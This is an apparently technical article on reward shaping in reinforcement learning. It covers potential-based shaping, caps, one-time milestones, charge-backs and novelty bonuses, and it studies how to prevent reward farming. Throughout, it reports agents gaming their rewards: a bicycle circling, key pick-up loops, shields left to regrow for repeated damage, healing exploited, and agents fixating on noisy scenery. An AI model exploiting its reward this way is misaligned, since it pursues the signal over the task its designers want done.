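$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s').$$

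That extra reward does not cancel. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the goal is worth 100 and has a potential of 0, and the state beside it has a potential of 120. Finishing from that state earns 100 − 120 = −20. With the correct formula, staying put earns −1.2 a step, or a discounted total of −120 if the agent stays forever, so it finishes. If the formula omits $\gamma$, staying put earns 0, so the agent does better by never finishing.

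A mismatch can also arise when someone changes only one of the discount factors. Suppose the shaping code keeps 0.99 while a later experiment raises the agent's own discount factor to 0.999. In the state with $\Phi = -10$, the agent still earns 0.1 a step for standing still, but over an unlimited future that is now worth 100 instead of 10. Entering the goal still gives 10 in shaping reward, so the agent does better by standing still if the goal's own reward is less than 90. Reading both values from the same variable prevents this.

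The proof so far assumes a fixed potential. Designers often want to revise it during training, as they or the agent learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the cancellation survives if the code takes each potential at the time of the visit:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ is the time the agent arrived in $s$ and $t'$ the time it arrived in $s'$. The number that the agent receives on entering a state is then the number it gives back on leaving, even if the designer has changed the potential in between.

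One experiment used potentials that never settle. An agent had to find a 41-step route through a maze, losing 1 point per step and earning 100 at the goal. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potential could be as high as the state's distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, both kinds of agent still learned the 41-step route, although they took longer than agents without shaping. Until then, people had argued that the potential must settle before the agent's learning can settle.

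The result no longer holds if the implementation looks up the old state's potential again when the agent leaves. Suppose a room has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives, and an update lowers it to 2 before the agent leaves. Ignoring the discount, the agent gained 5 for entering and should lose 5 for leaving, but the code subtracts only 2, for a net gain of 3. If the potential recovers while the agent is away, the agent can collect the difference on every visit. Storing the potential at arrival and subtracting that stored value at departure prevents this.

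How much the guarantee covers depends on where the revisions come from. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the potential changes as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma argues that policy invariance in the original environment does not follow in such cases, because the shaped reward depends on the agent's internal estimates as well as the state of the environment. Devlin and Kudenko's sum along a single run still cancels, however the potentials were produced. That cancellation is probably what matters most for preventing loops, but it doesn't show how well an agent learns when its rewards keep changing, and Bahrpeyma is right to treat policy invariance as a separate claim.

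Replay memory causes a further problem when the potentials change. Many algorithms store past steps and train on them again later, and each stored reward contains the potentials from when it was computed. In one run of the undiscounted bicycle example, the agent moves from the third position (potential 6) to the fourth (potential 9), and the stored reward is −1 + 9 − 6 = 2. After that run, the designer lowers the fourth position's potential to 6. In a later run, the agent steps back from the fourth position to the third, and the stored reward is −1 + 6 − 6 = −1. A learner that builds value estimates from stored steps can join these two steps and find a lap that earns 1 point, the same loop as under the original faulty bonus, even though no single run ever earned that point.

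Recomputing the stored rewards solves this if the code replaces both potentials in each step with current ones. Both moves then earn −1, and the lap again totals −2. Bahrpeyma warns against replacing only the potential of the state the agent enters, because the terms then no longer match. Even with full recomputation, each revision gives the learner a new problem. These problems all have the same optimal policies, but no theorem cited here guarantees that the learner will converge while the problem keeps changing.

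When several agents learn at once, policy invariance means only that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-agent coordination game that Devlin and Kudenko tested, agents without shaping learned the best joint policy less than 10 percent of the time. Agents with random potentials learned it more often, and never settled on a combination that was not an equilibrium without shaping.

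### Building a potential from distance or subgoals

The ideal potential of a state is the return the agent would get from there by acting optimally. Shaping with this potential makes the optimal return zero from every state, so the best action is the one with the highest average immediate reward. Knowing these values exactly would make training unnecessary, but a rough estimate of them makes a usable potential.

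Klassen's slides describe an estimate from distance. An agent crosses a square grid to the opposite corner and pays 1 point per step. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an attempt to approach the goal gains about 0.8 squares. From $d$ squares away, the trip should take about $d/0.8$ steps, which gives

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{d}{0.8}.$$

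The potential is −12.5 at ten squares from the goal and −11.25 at nine. An attempt to approach the goal raises the potential by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 on average, which just offsets the step penalty. Any move away from the goal gives a negative total reward, so the agent can tell good moves from bad ones long before it first reaches the corner. The goal automatically gets the right potential because its distance is zero, but the code has to handle timeouts separately.

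The same construction would have stopped Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle from circling. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the bicycle loses as much reward on the half of the circle that leads away from the goal as it gains on the other half. Using straight-line distance can still lead an agent into a dead end behind a wall, but it can't make staying there optimal.

For tasks with stages, Ng, Harada and Russell counted subgoals. In a version of the grid with four flags, the agent has to collect the flags in order and then go to the goal, which makes five stages. If $n$ is the number of flags it has and $t$ a guess at the steps needed for the whole task, the potential is

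$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t.$$

The 0.5 is there because the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. With $t = 50$, the potential starts at −45, rises by 10 with each flag, and reaches −5 when the agent has all four.

For this to work, the state has to record which subgoals the agent has reached, and the potential has to fall when the agent undoes one. In DoorKey, for example, a designer could set the potential to 0 while the agent is empty-handed, 0.2 while it holds the key, and 0.5 once the door is open. At $\gamma = 0.99$, picking up the key earns 0.198. Dropping it one step later loses 0.2, which is 0.198 after discounting, so the agents that farmed the fixed bonus for the key would have earned nothing by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. Once the door is open, the potential should stay at 0.5 whether or not the agent still has the key. Otherwise, the agent will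 lose reward for putting down a key it no longer needs.

### Potentials from language and vision-language models

Formulas like these need a measure of progress, and many tasks don't have one. A model whose judgement is only partly reliable can reasonably supply the potential, because errors in a potential can't change which policies are optimal.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) applied potential-based shaping to simulated robot arms that open drawers, press buttons and turn stove knobs. They gave a vision-language model two camera images and a short description of the goal, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They used these comparisons to train a second model that scores any single image, and used the score as the potential. Terminal states had a potential of zero, so the shaping subtracted the previous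 state's potential when the arm reached the goal. They kept the score between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, so that this last step still earned a positive reward. Each time the scoring model changed, they recomputed the shaping rewards in replay memory.

The comparisons were often poor. On seven tasks, the models' accuracy ranged from 48 to 75 percent, while always naming the same image would have scored 49.5 percent. On four of them, the model chose whichever image came second at least 80 percent of the time. Müller and Kudenko also tested the same kind of feedback as a direct reward, adding it to the task reward without taking differences. On three of five tasks in their main comparison, the direct reward interfered with learning a good policy. The potential-based version did not have this problem.

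Their harshest test replaced the model with a labeller of fixed accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, so that the potential rewarded moving away from the goal, agents on a door-opening task still learned to optimise the task reward. A camera view that the scoring model scores too highly is harmless for the same reason. The agent loses the extra reward when it leaves that view or when the episode ends.

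Müller and Kudenko cite Devlin and Kudenko for the claim that a changing potential preserves the optimal policies. Strictly, that proof doesn't cover Müller and Kudenko's procedure, because the proof uses the potentials from the time of each visit and their code overwrites those values. They can rely only on the original 1999 guarantee, which applies separately to each version of the potential. They acknowledge that the frequent changes may hinder convergence.

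In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to split a task into subgoals and to rate from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential $\Phi(s,g)$ is that rating times a constant $c$, where $g$ is the current subgoal. They state that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the ratings are, whereas a mistake can change the optimal policy when a language model writes the whole reward function.

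The evidence for their version is thin. In their one training experiment they switched the shaping off, because rating every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. They also checked the claim by calculation on a three-state problem with four sets of potentials, and the optimal policy stayed the same each time. But their figures show that they did not set the potential of the final state to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report an optimal shaped return of 0.71, but it would be −0.1 if the final state's potential were zero. Their four sets happened not to expose the error, but potentials of 0, 0 and −10 would have. With those potentials and their discount factor of 0.9, finishing earns −7.2, which is worse than the −1 earned by staying at the start forever.

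The shaping reward itself also has a gap. It is defined as $\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$, with the same subgoal in both terms. Suppose $c = 1$ and the agent completes "pick up the key". The rating rises from 0 to 1 and the agent earns $\gamma$. The subgoal then switches to "open the door", for which the rating is 0, so the next step subtracts 0 instead of 1. The agent has in effect received a fixed bonus for finishing a subgoal. The planner revises its plan at intervals, so if the agent drops the key and the planner makes picking it up the subgoal again, the agent can earn the bonus again, which is the DoorKey loop the method was meant to rule out.

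Using the new subgoal in the first term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$, restores the cancellation. This change alone would guide the agent poorly, because the potential would drop from 1 to 0 each time the agent completed a subgoal. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the potential removes the drop, as long as the count falls when the planner puts a completed subgoal back on the list.

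## Paying once, capping and penalising

Potential-based shaping needs a value for every state, and designers often use something simpler. They reward an achievement only once, cap the total reward for a behaviour, penalise every step, remove a reward when the agent undoes the act that produced it, or reward novelty, which fades with repetition. Each remedy stops only some loops, and most can change which policy is best.

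### Milestones that pay once

A *milestone* is a defined point of partial completion that earns a reward. If DoorKey's designer gives 0.2 only the first time the agent picks up the key, dropping it and picking it up again earns nothing. But the reward now depends on whether the agent has already picked up the key in that episode, so the agent needs a record of that.

Suppose a switch gives a bonus on the first press only, and the agent can't see whether it has already pressed it. An agent that always acts the same way when it sees the same thing will either press forever or never press. If it presses with probability 0.9 each time and otherwise leaves, it collects the bonus in 90 percent of episodes, but it presses nine times per episode on average, and about eight of those presses earn nothing. If a light showed that the switch had been used, the agent could press once and leave.

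Ng, Harada and Russell used such a record in their grid with four flags, and Klassen notes that they enlarged the set of states to hold it. Because the order of the flags is fixed, the record has only five possible values and the number of states grows at most fivefold. If any order were allowed, the record would have 16 possible values, or 1,024 with ten flags.

Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, propose writing the whole reward as a finite state machine and showing its structure to the agent. The machine has a small number of stages. Events move it from one stage to another, and each move can carry a reward. A machine for DoorKey could look like this:

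| Stage | Event | Reward | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key not yet found | agent picks up the key | 0.2 | Key found |
| Key found | agent opens the door | 0.3 | Door opened |
| Door opened | agent reaches the goal | 1 | End |

All other events give no reward and leave the stage unchanged, so an agent that drops the key stays in "Key found" and gets nothing for picking it up again. A reviewer can also check such a machine for farming by looking for cycles. This one has none, so no episode can earn more than 1.5. A machine for a delivery robot would need a cycle, and the reviewer would then add up the rewards around it.

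*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) uses one-time rewards in a much larger game, in which the player walks between towns, trains creatures and fights other trainers. The agent received a reward of 2 for each completed event, such as an important battle, and 0.005 for each map position it reached for the first time in an episode. Its input included flags for completed events and an image showing which nearby positions it had visited.

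A one-time bonus can still make a detour worthwhile. Suppose heading straight for the goal is worth 100, γ is 0.99, and a coin two steps off the route gives 5 once. The coin is worth 5 × 0.99 = 4.95, and the four-step round trip reduces the goal's value by (1 − 0.99⁴) × 100 = 3.94, so the agent fetches the coin. Its total return rises to about 101, but its task return falls to about 96.

Many small one-time bonuses can have a much larger effect. When Pleines and colleagues multiplied the navigation reward by ten, their agents did almost nothing but explore. They avoided battles and menus to save steps, and rarely beat the first gym leader, although no position ever earned a reward twice. The discount factor of 0.997 helps explain this. An agent that found a new position at every step would collect a discounted total of at most 0.005/0.003 ≈ 1.7 under the original reward, which is less than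 the reward for one event. With the larger reward it would collect up to 16.7, as much as for eight events. When the navigation reward was removed entirely, the agents reached none of the game's milestones.

### Caps and diminishing payments

If a behaviour can earn at most $N$ payments of size $b$ in an episode, farming it adds at most $Nb$ to the return. The same number limits the damage to the task. Let $J$ be the task return, $\pi^*$ the best policy for the task alone, and $\pi$ the best policy once the designer has added the bonus. The total return of $\pi$ is at most $J(\pi) + Nb$, and it must be at least $J(\pi^*)$, or $\pi^*$ would be the better policy. Therefore

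$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - Nb.$$

With a goal worth 100 and a cap of 20 intermediate rewards of 1 each, the best policy has a task return of at least 80, so it cannot abandon the goal, but it may collect every intermediate reward first. At γ = 0.999, a two-step lap earns 1 and reduces the goal's discounted value by only 0.20, so the agent makes 20 laps and reaches the goal 40 steps late. Its task return falls by about 4, well within the maximum loss of 20.

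This comparison uses the value of the goal from the agent's current position, which can be much lower than the reward for reaching the goal. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes agents for Pokémon battles whose reward gave winning a weight of 100, and health, status effects and knockouts weights of 1 or less. The agents still tended to use recovery moves to stay alive in clearly lost positions. Once an agent can't win, the weight of 100 no longer favours any move over another, so the smaller terms presumably determine its choice.

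*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) documents a full set of caps for an agent that OpenAI trained to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which requires a long sequence of simpler items. The designers estimated how many of each item a human player would gather on the way and rewarded the agent only up to that number. They also divided each item's base reward by that number, because otherwise the agent might have collected bulk items such as planks and neglected single ones such as the crafting table. The agent earned 1/8 for each of the first eight logs, 1/20 for each of the first 20 planks, and 1 for the first crafting table.

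All the capped items together can earn 24. Three diamonds and the first diamond pickaxe add 16. Coal and torches, which are useful but not ingredients of the pickaxe, can earn 4 in all, too little to replace the reward lost by giving up on the diamonds. According to *Interpretability in Action* (2024), the trained agent gets an iron pickaxe in about 80 percent of episodes, diamonds in 20 percent and a diamond pickaxe in 2 percent. It clearly moves on from the early items, but the caps are not the only reason, because the agent first learned from 70,000 hours of human play.

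The designers left diamonds and diamond pickaxes uncapped so that the agent would keep producing them. A reviewer should check these items first. If the code counted every pick-up, the agent could earn 8/3 each time it dropped a diamond and collected it again. Caps also don't ensure that earning one reward prepares the agent to earn the next. The quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs a crafting table to make its next tool.

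Some designers shrink a repeated reward instead of stopping it. Rewards of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never total more than 2, but the total of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on grows without limit, reaching about 5.2 after 100 rewards and 7.5 after 1,000. The agent keeps looping until the next reward is worth less than what it loses by delaying. Because each lap earns less than the one before, the earlier rule no longer applies that either every lap is worthwhile or none is.

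Pleines and colleagues used a simpler reduction. Their agent earned 0.5 per level until its creatures' levels added up to 22, then a quarter as much for each further level. The lower rate was meant to discourage the agent from fighting weak wild creatures indefinitely, but it didn't cap the reward for levels.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI trained agents for a team battle game using intermediate rewards that shrank exponentially with game time. This was meant to keep the late game, when powerful characters collect far more reward, from dominating training. The reduction depends on elapsed time, not repetition, so an agent that repeated a rewarded action early in the game would still earn nearly the full reward each time.

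### A cost per step

If a lap earns a reward of $L$ and takes $k$ steps, a penalty of $c$ per step makes the lap's net reward negative only if $c > L/k$, ignoring discounting. In Klassen's bicycle example, there was already a penalty of 1 per step, but each two-step lap earned a bonus of 3, so the penalty would have had to exceed 1.5.

In some loops, the agent earns reward on almost every step. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for DoorKey and similar tasks. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, with a success rate of about 5 percent. A penalty of 0.02 per step would have cancelled this bonus exactly, along with any guidance it gave, so deleting the bonus would have been simpler.

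A step cost larger than the loop's gain per step stops the agent from looping on its way to the goal, but the agent may still loop instead of going there. Suppose an agent is 100 steps from a goal worth 20, in an episode of at most 200 steps, with a step cost of 1. Reaching the goal earns 20 − 100 = −80. Looping until time runs out, with a gain of 0.9 per step before the cost, earns 200 × (0.9 − 1) = −20. Finishing is better only if the goal is worth more than 80.

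Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) report in *BAMDP Shaping* that a step penalty failed to prevent reward farming in Mountain Car. In this task, a car starts in a valley and must first drive up the opposite slope to build enough momentum to reach the goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the goal or after 200 steps. When they added a reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the added reward.

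A step cost can also teach an agent to fail quickly. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and takes 50 steps to reach, an unsuccessful attempt lasts the full 200 steps, and a lava pit 10 steps away ends the episode. At a cost of 1 per step, success earns 50, an unsuccessful attempt earns −200, and walking into the lava earns −10. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, trying for the goal is better only when

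$$50p - 200(1-p) > -10,$$

which requires a success rate above 76 percent. An untrained agent is nowhere near that, so it learns to walk into the lava and gets little further practice at reaching the goal. Cutting the cost to 0.1 lowers the required rate to about 17 percent. The designer can also charge for the unused steps when the agent fails, so that ending the episode early saves nothing. Another option is to let the episode continue after a failure, as *Video PreTraining (VPT)* does. Its agent loses its items when it dies and carries on in the same Minecraft world.

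Designers can also target repetition itself, which leaves ordinary steps unaffected. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) added several layers of protection against loops and button spam to a Pokémon Red environment, where both were common. Such rules cover only the patterns their designer defined. For example, a penalty for the third identical command in a row doesn't affect an agent that alternates between two commands.

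### Taking the reward back

When an agent can earn the same reward repeatedly because the effect of its action gets undone, the designer can subtract the reward each time that happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a first-hand account of a benchmark without this penalty, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle and earns reward for damaging enemies, some of which have shields that grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, even when they could have destroyed the enemies. Subtracting the reward for shield damage as the shields grew back would have reduced the gain from each cycle to zero, before discounting.

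In Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, getting hurt and then recovering earns no net reward. The agent loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each point regained, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). It also earns 1 for each of 22 achievements unlocked, and *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) gives the best possible total for an episode as 22.

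In Pokémon Red, Pleines and colleagues rewarded healing but did not penalise damage. The healing reward was 2.5 times the fraction of health restored to each creature, so healing one creature from nearly zero to full earned more than completing an event. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur passed the first milestone in 94 percent of runs but never reached the second. The researchers attribute this failure to exploitation of the healing reward.

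Discounting makes a later charge smaller than the original reward, but it doesn't reopen the loop. If the agent earns $b$, loses $b$ again $D$ steps later and needs $k > D$ steps for the whole lap, repeating this forever is worth

$$\frac{1-\gamma^D}{1-\gamma^k}\,b < b.$$

An agent that does the act once and keeps the result earns the full $b$. The penalty therefore turns a repeatable reward into something like a one-time milestone, and collecting it can still be worth a detour.

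To remove that effect too, the designer would have to scale the later charge up to $b\gamma^{-D}$. At γ = 0.99, the charge is 2.7 times the reward after 100 steps and about 23,000 times after 1,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that apply this scaled charge automatically, either after a fixed delay or at the end of the episode. In the long episodes of Montezuma's Revenge, agents charged the whole amount at the end never earned any points in the game. A one-step delay worked best, but those agents still scored lower than agents that kept their bonuses. Potential-based shaping avoids one huge charge by spreading it over the steps in between.

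A charge-back stops a loop only if the code detects the reversal. It has no effect on an agent that collects reward by staying where it is, since nothing gets undone. It can also punish useful work. In Minecraft, crafting a table uses up planks, so deducting reward for every plank that leaves the agent's inventory would discourage the agent from crafting one.

### Novelty bonuses and unpredictable scenery

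A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar. In a small grid, the code can count visits to each state. An agent in a larger environment rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so the code needs a measure of similarity between states. One common method, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to predict the output of a fixed random network and uses the prediction error as the bonus. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and falls as the network learns.

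Unpredictable scenery can keep such a bonus high. In an account included by Dharna and colleagues, Peter Whidden describes an early Pokémon Red agent that earned a reward whenever the screen had no close match among stored screens. The agent left its starting room quickly, then stayed in a part of the first town where moving water, flowers and people kept combining into new screens. Ten independent elements with four positions each would give more than a million combinations. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. Counting map positions, as Pleines and colleagues later did, avoids this problem because moving water doesn't change the agent's position.

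Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, after an agent that keeps watching a television with randomly changing channels. Forbes and colleagues describe a related behaviour, "dancing with skulls", in which agents trained with RND seek out danger in Montezuma's Revenge.

The size of the bonus also matters. Wang and colleagues tried three weights for RND on a small version of DoorKey that agents solved in 99.8 percent of episodes without any bonus. With a weight of 0.01, the agents solved it every time, but with 0.1 their success rate fell to about 15 percent. The agents did not solve a larger version with any of the three weights.

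Lidayan and colleagues prevent noise from yielding reward indefinitely by basing the potential on everything the agent has experienced during training. In their 100-lever example, only one lever gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, so it never falls and can't exceed 100. They prove that with any potential that is bounded and never decreases, the policy that maximises the shaped return eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best task return. The shaping rewards in an episode cancel except for the potential at the end, and a bounded potential that never decreases must eventually stop rising noticeably. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

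The record of what has already been rewarded has to last through all of training, because a bonus for new positions that resets every episode, as in Pokémon Red, can keep making the same detour worthwhile. Designers should also check tasks in which the agent can end an episode early, because once the potential settles at a positive value $c$, every further step earns $-(1-\gamma)c$, which acts as a penalty for each step.

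In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues based a shaping bonus on a smoothed version of the greatest distance the car had reached from the valley bottom so far in training. The agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping and did not farm the bonus. An ordinary potential based on the car's current distance was also safe but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back to gain momentum.

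For the noisy TV, they suggest splitting the curiosity bonus in two. One part uses a fixed model's prediction error as an ordinary potential, so staying in front of the TV brings no lasting gain. The other part rewards improvements in the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, and watching random channels can't keep raising that accuracy. The designer may replace the fixed model and examples between training updates, but not during an episode.

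Forbes and colleagues take another approach with ADOPS, short for Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping. The method adjusts each bonus using separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. Let $V_E$ be the task return expected under the current policy and $Q_E$ the task return expected if the agent takes a particular action first. $V_I$ is the expected return from bonuses, $F$ the original bonus and $s'$ the next state. If $Q_E < V_E$, the action is worse for the task, and ADOPS adds

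$$F_2 = \min\big(0,\; V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F - \epsilon\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Suppose watching the flowers for a step lowers the expected task return from 10 to 9.9 and earns a bonus of 1, while the expected return from later bonuses is 5 in both states. At γ = 0.99, ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.15. Watching is then worth just under 9.9 + 0.15 + 4.95 = 15, slightly less than the 15 expected from following the current policy. For actions that are at least as good for the task, a matching rule raises the bonus where necessary.

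Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the set of optimal policies if the estimates are exact and training settles only on policies that no single changed action would improve, in a specified sense. Real estimates are often poor early on. Before the agent has earned any task reward, they may be the same for every action. The rule then lowers no bonus, and the agent can keep watching the flowers. The version of ADOPS that did best in Montezuma's Revenge phases the correction in gradually as the estimates improve. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than uncorrected RND (p = 0.038).

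## Choosing between faster learning and an unchanged objective

Adding a potential difference to the task reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but most bonuses, caps and step penalties can change it. Designers use them anyway because they hope the agent will learn faster. Whether they are worth the risk depends on how much faster the agent learns, and on whether it would ever have found the best policy for the original objective without them.

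### Two views of what a reward is for

In their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig advise designers to measure "what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment", not how they think the agent should behave. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) quote this rule in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and note that Sutton and Barto give nearly the same one in their reinforcement learning textbook. Sutton and Barto add that knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

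The best argument for the rule is that experience can correct a wrong starting guess but not a wrong reward. Suppose a designer believes that good drivers rarely change lanes. If this belief goes into the starting policy, the car rarely changes lanes at first but learns to do so where it prevents a crash. If it goes into the reward, the reward penalizes every lane change equally however long the car trains, even one that gives a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving rewarded such means to an end, including steering straight, passing other vehicles and staying in lane. They also warn that a shaping reward can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. A designer who sees faster early learning may never notice this lower limit.

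The opposing view starts from the agent's limits. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward as the one whose learner scores best on the designer's own measure:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big].$$

Here $h_r$ is everything that happens to an agent while it learns from reward $r$, $F$ is the designer's measure, and the average is over the environments the agent has to work in. The definition doesn't require $r^*$ to resemble $F$. If an agent can't work out the best policy for $F$, it may score higher on $F$ by pursuing a different objective.

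*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) demonstrates this with a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it needs to look eight steps ahead to find the reward for eating. When it can't look that far, all its actions seem equally good and it moves at random.

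Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place, and searched for the best weights at each planning depth. This made the bird explore systematically. At some depths it did at least as well as a bird that looked two steps further ahead but earned reward only for eating. The added reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird ignores rewards, or at depth 8 and above, where it can plan the whole trip.

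In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but saw the worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about 0.09 worms per 10,000 steps, far fewer than the 60 it would have eaten by moving at random. With the best combined reward, it ate 745. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate 1,153.

That combined reward looks open to farming. The search gave a weight of 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently and only 0.147 to eating, so the bird could collect most of the available reward by touring the corridors without eating. The reward still worked because touring leads this bird to worms. Sorg and colleagues stress that the best reward depends on the agent's limits, so a bird with a better memory would probably need a different one.

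They also chose the weights by running many simulated birds and counting worms. A designer who adjusts a bonus by hand until the learning curve looks good has not done this. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls the earlier results "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, meaning that a better reward exists. The worm counts leave out the computation needed to find it.

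### Why a potential amounts to a starting guess

Potential-based shaping is one way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice, because a fixed potential acts like a set of starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values $Q(s,a)$. After each step, the learner moves one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The error is the gap between that target and the old entry.

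Take two learners with the same experience. One starts with a table $Q$ and receives shaping from a potential $\Phi$. The other receives no shaping, but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Their errors are

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every next action $a'$, it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both learners therefore change their entry by the same amount, so the tables still differ by exactly $\Phi$ before the next step, and the same argument applies to that step.

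In the undiscounted bicycle example, suppose the agent steps right from the third position (potential 6) to the fourth (potential 9), and each update closes half the error. The shaped learner's estimate for this step starts at 0. It receives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, so the estimate rises to 1. The unshaped learner's estimate starts at 6 and its target is −1 + 9 = 8, so the estimate rises to 7. For both learners, the estimate for stepping right is now 1 point higher than the estimate for stepping left. Most learners choose actions by the differences between their estimates, so these two behave identically.

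For tasks with a limited number of states, Wiewiora therefore recommends setting the initial values in the table and leaving the reward unchanged. A potential may still be useful when the states are continuous, especially if it uses information missing from the learner's representation of the state.

The equivalence also limits how much a potential can help. Wiewiora points out that the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment is deterministic.

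In the earlier example, with a goal worth 1 and a potential of −10 everywhere else, standing still earns 0.1 in shaping at each step. A learner whose value estimates start at zero soon rates standing still above the actions it has not tried. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it stands still forever, although going to the goal would earn slightly more. This looks like farming, even though no loop gives an advantage and policy invariance holds. With a potential of +10 instead, standing still loses 0.1 at each step, and the learner moves on to untried actions. A designer can therefore add the same amount to every potential except the goal's, so that none is below what the agent could earn by acting well. Much higher potentials also slow learning, because the learner has to discover that each value is inflated.

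### Learners that use the return directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest version makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed it. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the average update for this kind of learner. Shaping lowers the return after a visit to state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, whichever action the agent takes there. Because the action probabilities always add up to 1, the effects of subtracting the same amount from every action's return cancel out on average.

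Single updates do change. Suppose an episode consists of one choice between action A, worth 1, and action B, worth 0, and the agent currently picks each half the time. If one number in the policy sets the odds, the update to that number is half the return after A and minus half the return after B. A positive update makes A more likely.

| Potential of the state | Update after A | Update after B | Average | Variance |
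|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.56 |

A potential of 0.5, the average the agent currently earns, removes the noise. A potential of 3 multiplies the variance by 25, and each time the agent tries A, it becomes less likely to choose A again. Gupta and colleagues note that this can easily happen when a designer sets the potential to the optimal return while the policy is still poor. For a Q-learner, however, the optimal return is the ideal potential, so the right choice depends on the algorithm.

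This result also means that a potential can't help such a learner find a goal that none of its runs reach. If every run in a batch earns a task return of zero, shaping adds only noise to the update. Many current methods combine a policy gradient with learned value estimates, and these methods probably benefit more from shaping, since a potential can make up for poor early estimates.

### What experiments found

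Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method in 1999 on the grid where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the opposite corner. According to Klassen, they compared no shaping with the full distance-based potential and with half of it. With the full potential, an attempt to move towards the goal earns about 0 on average and an attempt to move away about −2. With half the potential, the figures are about −0.5 and −1.5, so the agent can still tell the directions apart immediately. They also tried two potentials on the grid with flags, one more finely tuned than the other. Klassen concludes that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice. But distance predicts the remaining penalty almost perfectly on an open grid, and few real tasks have such a good estimate available.

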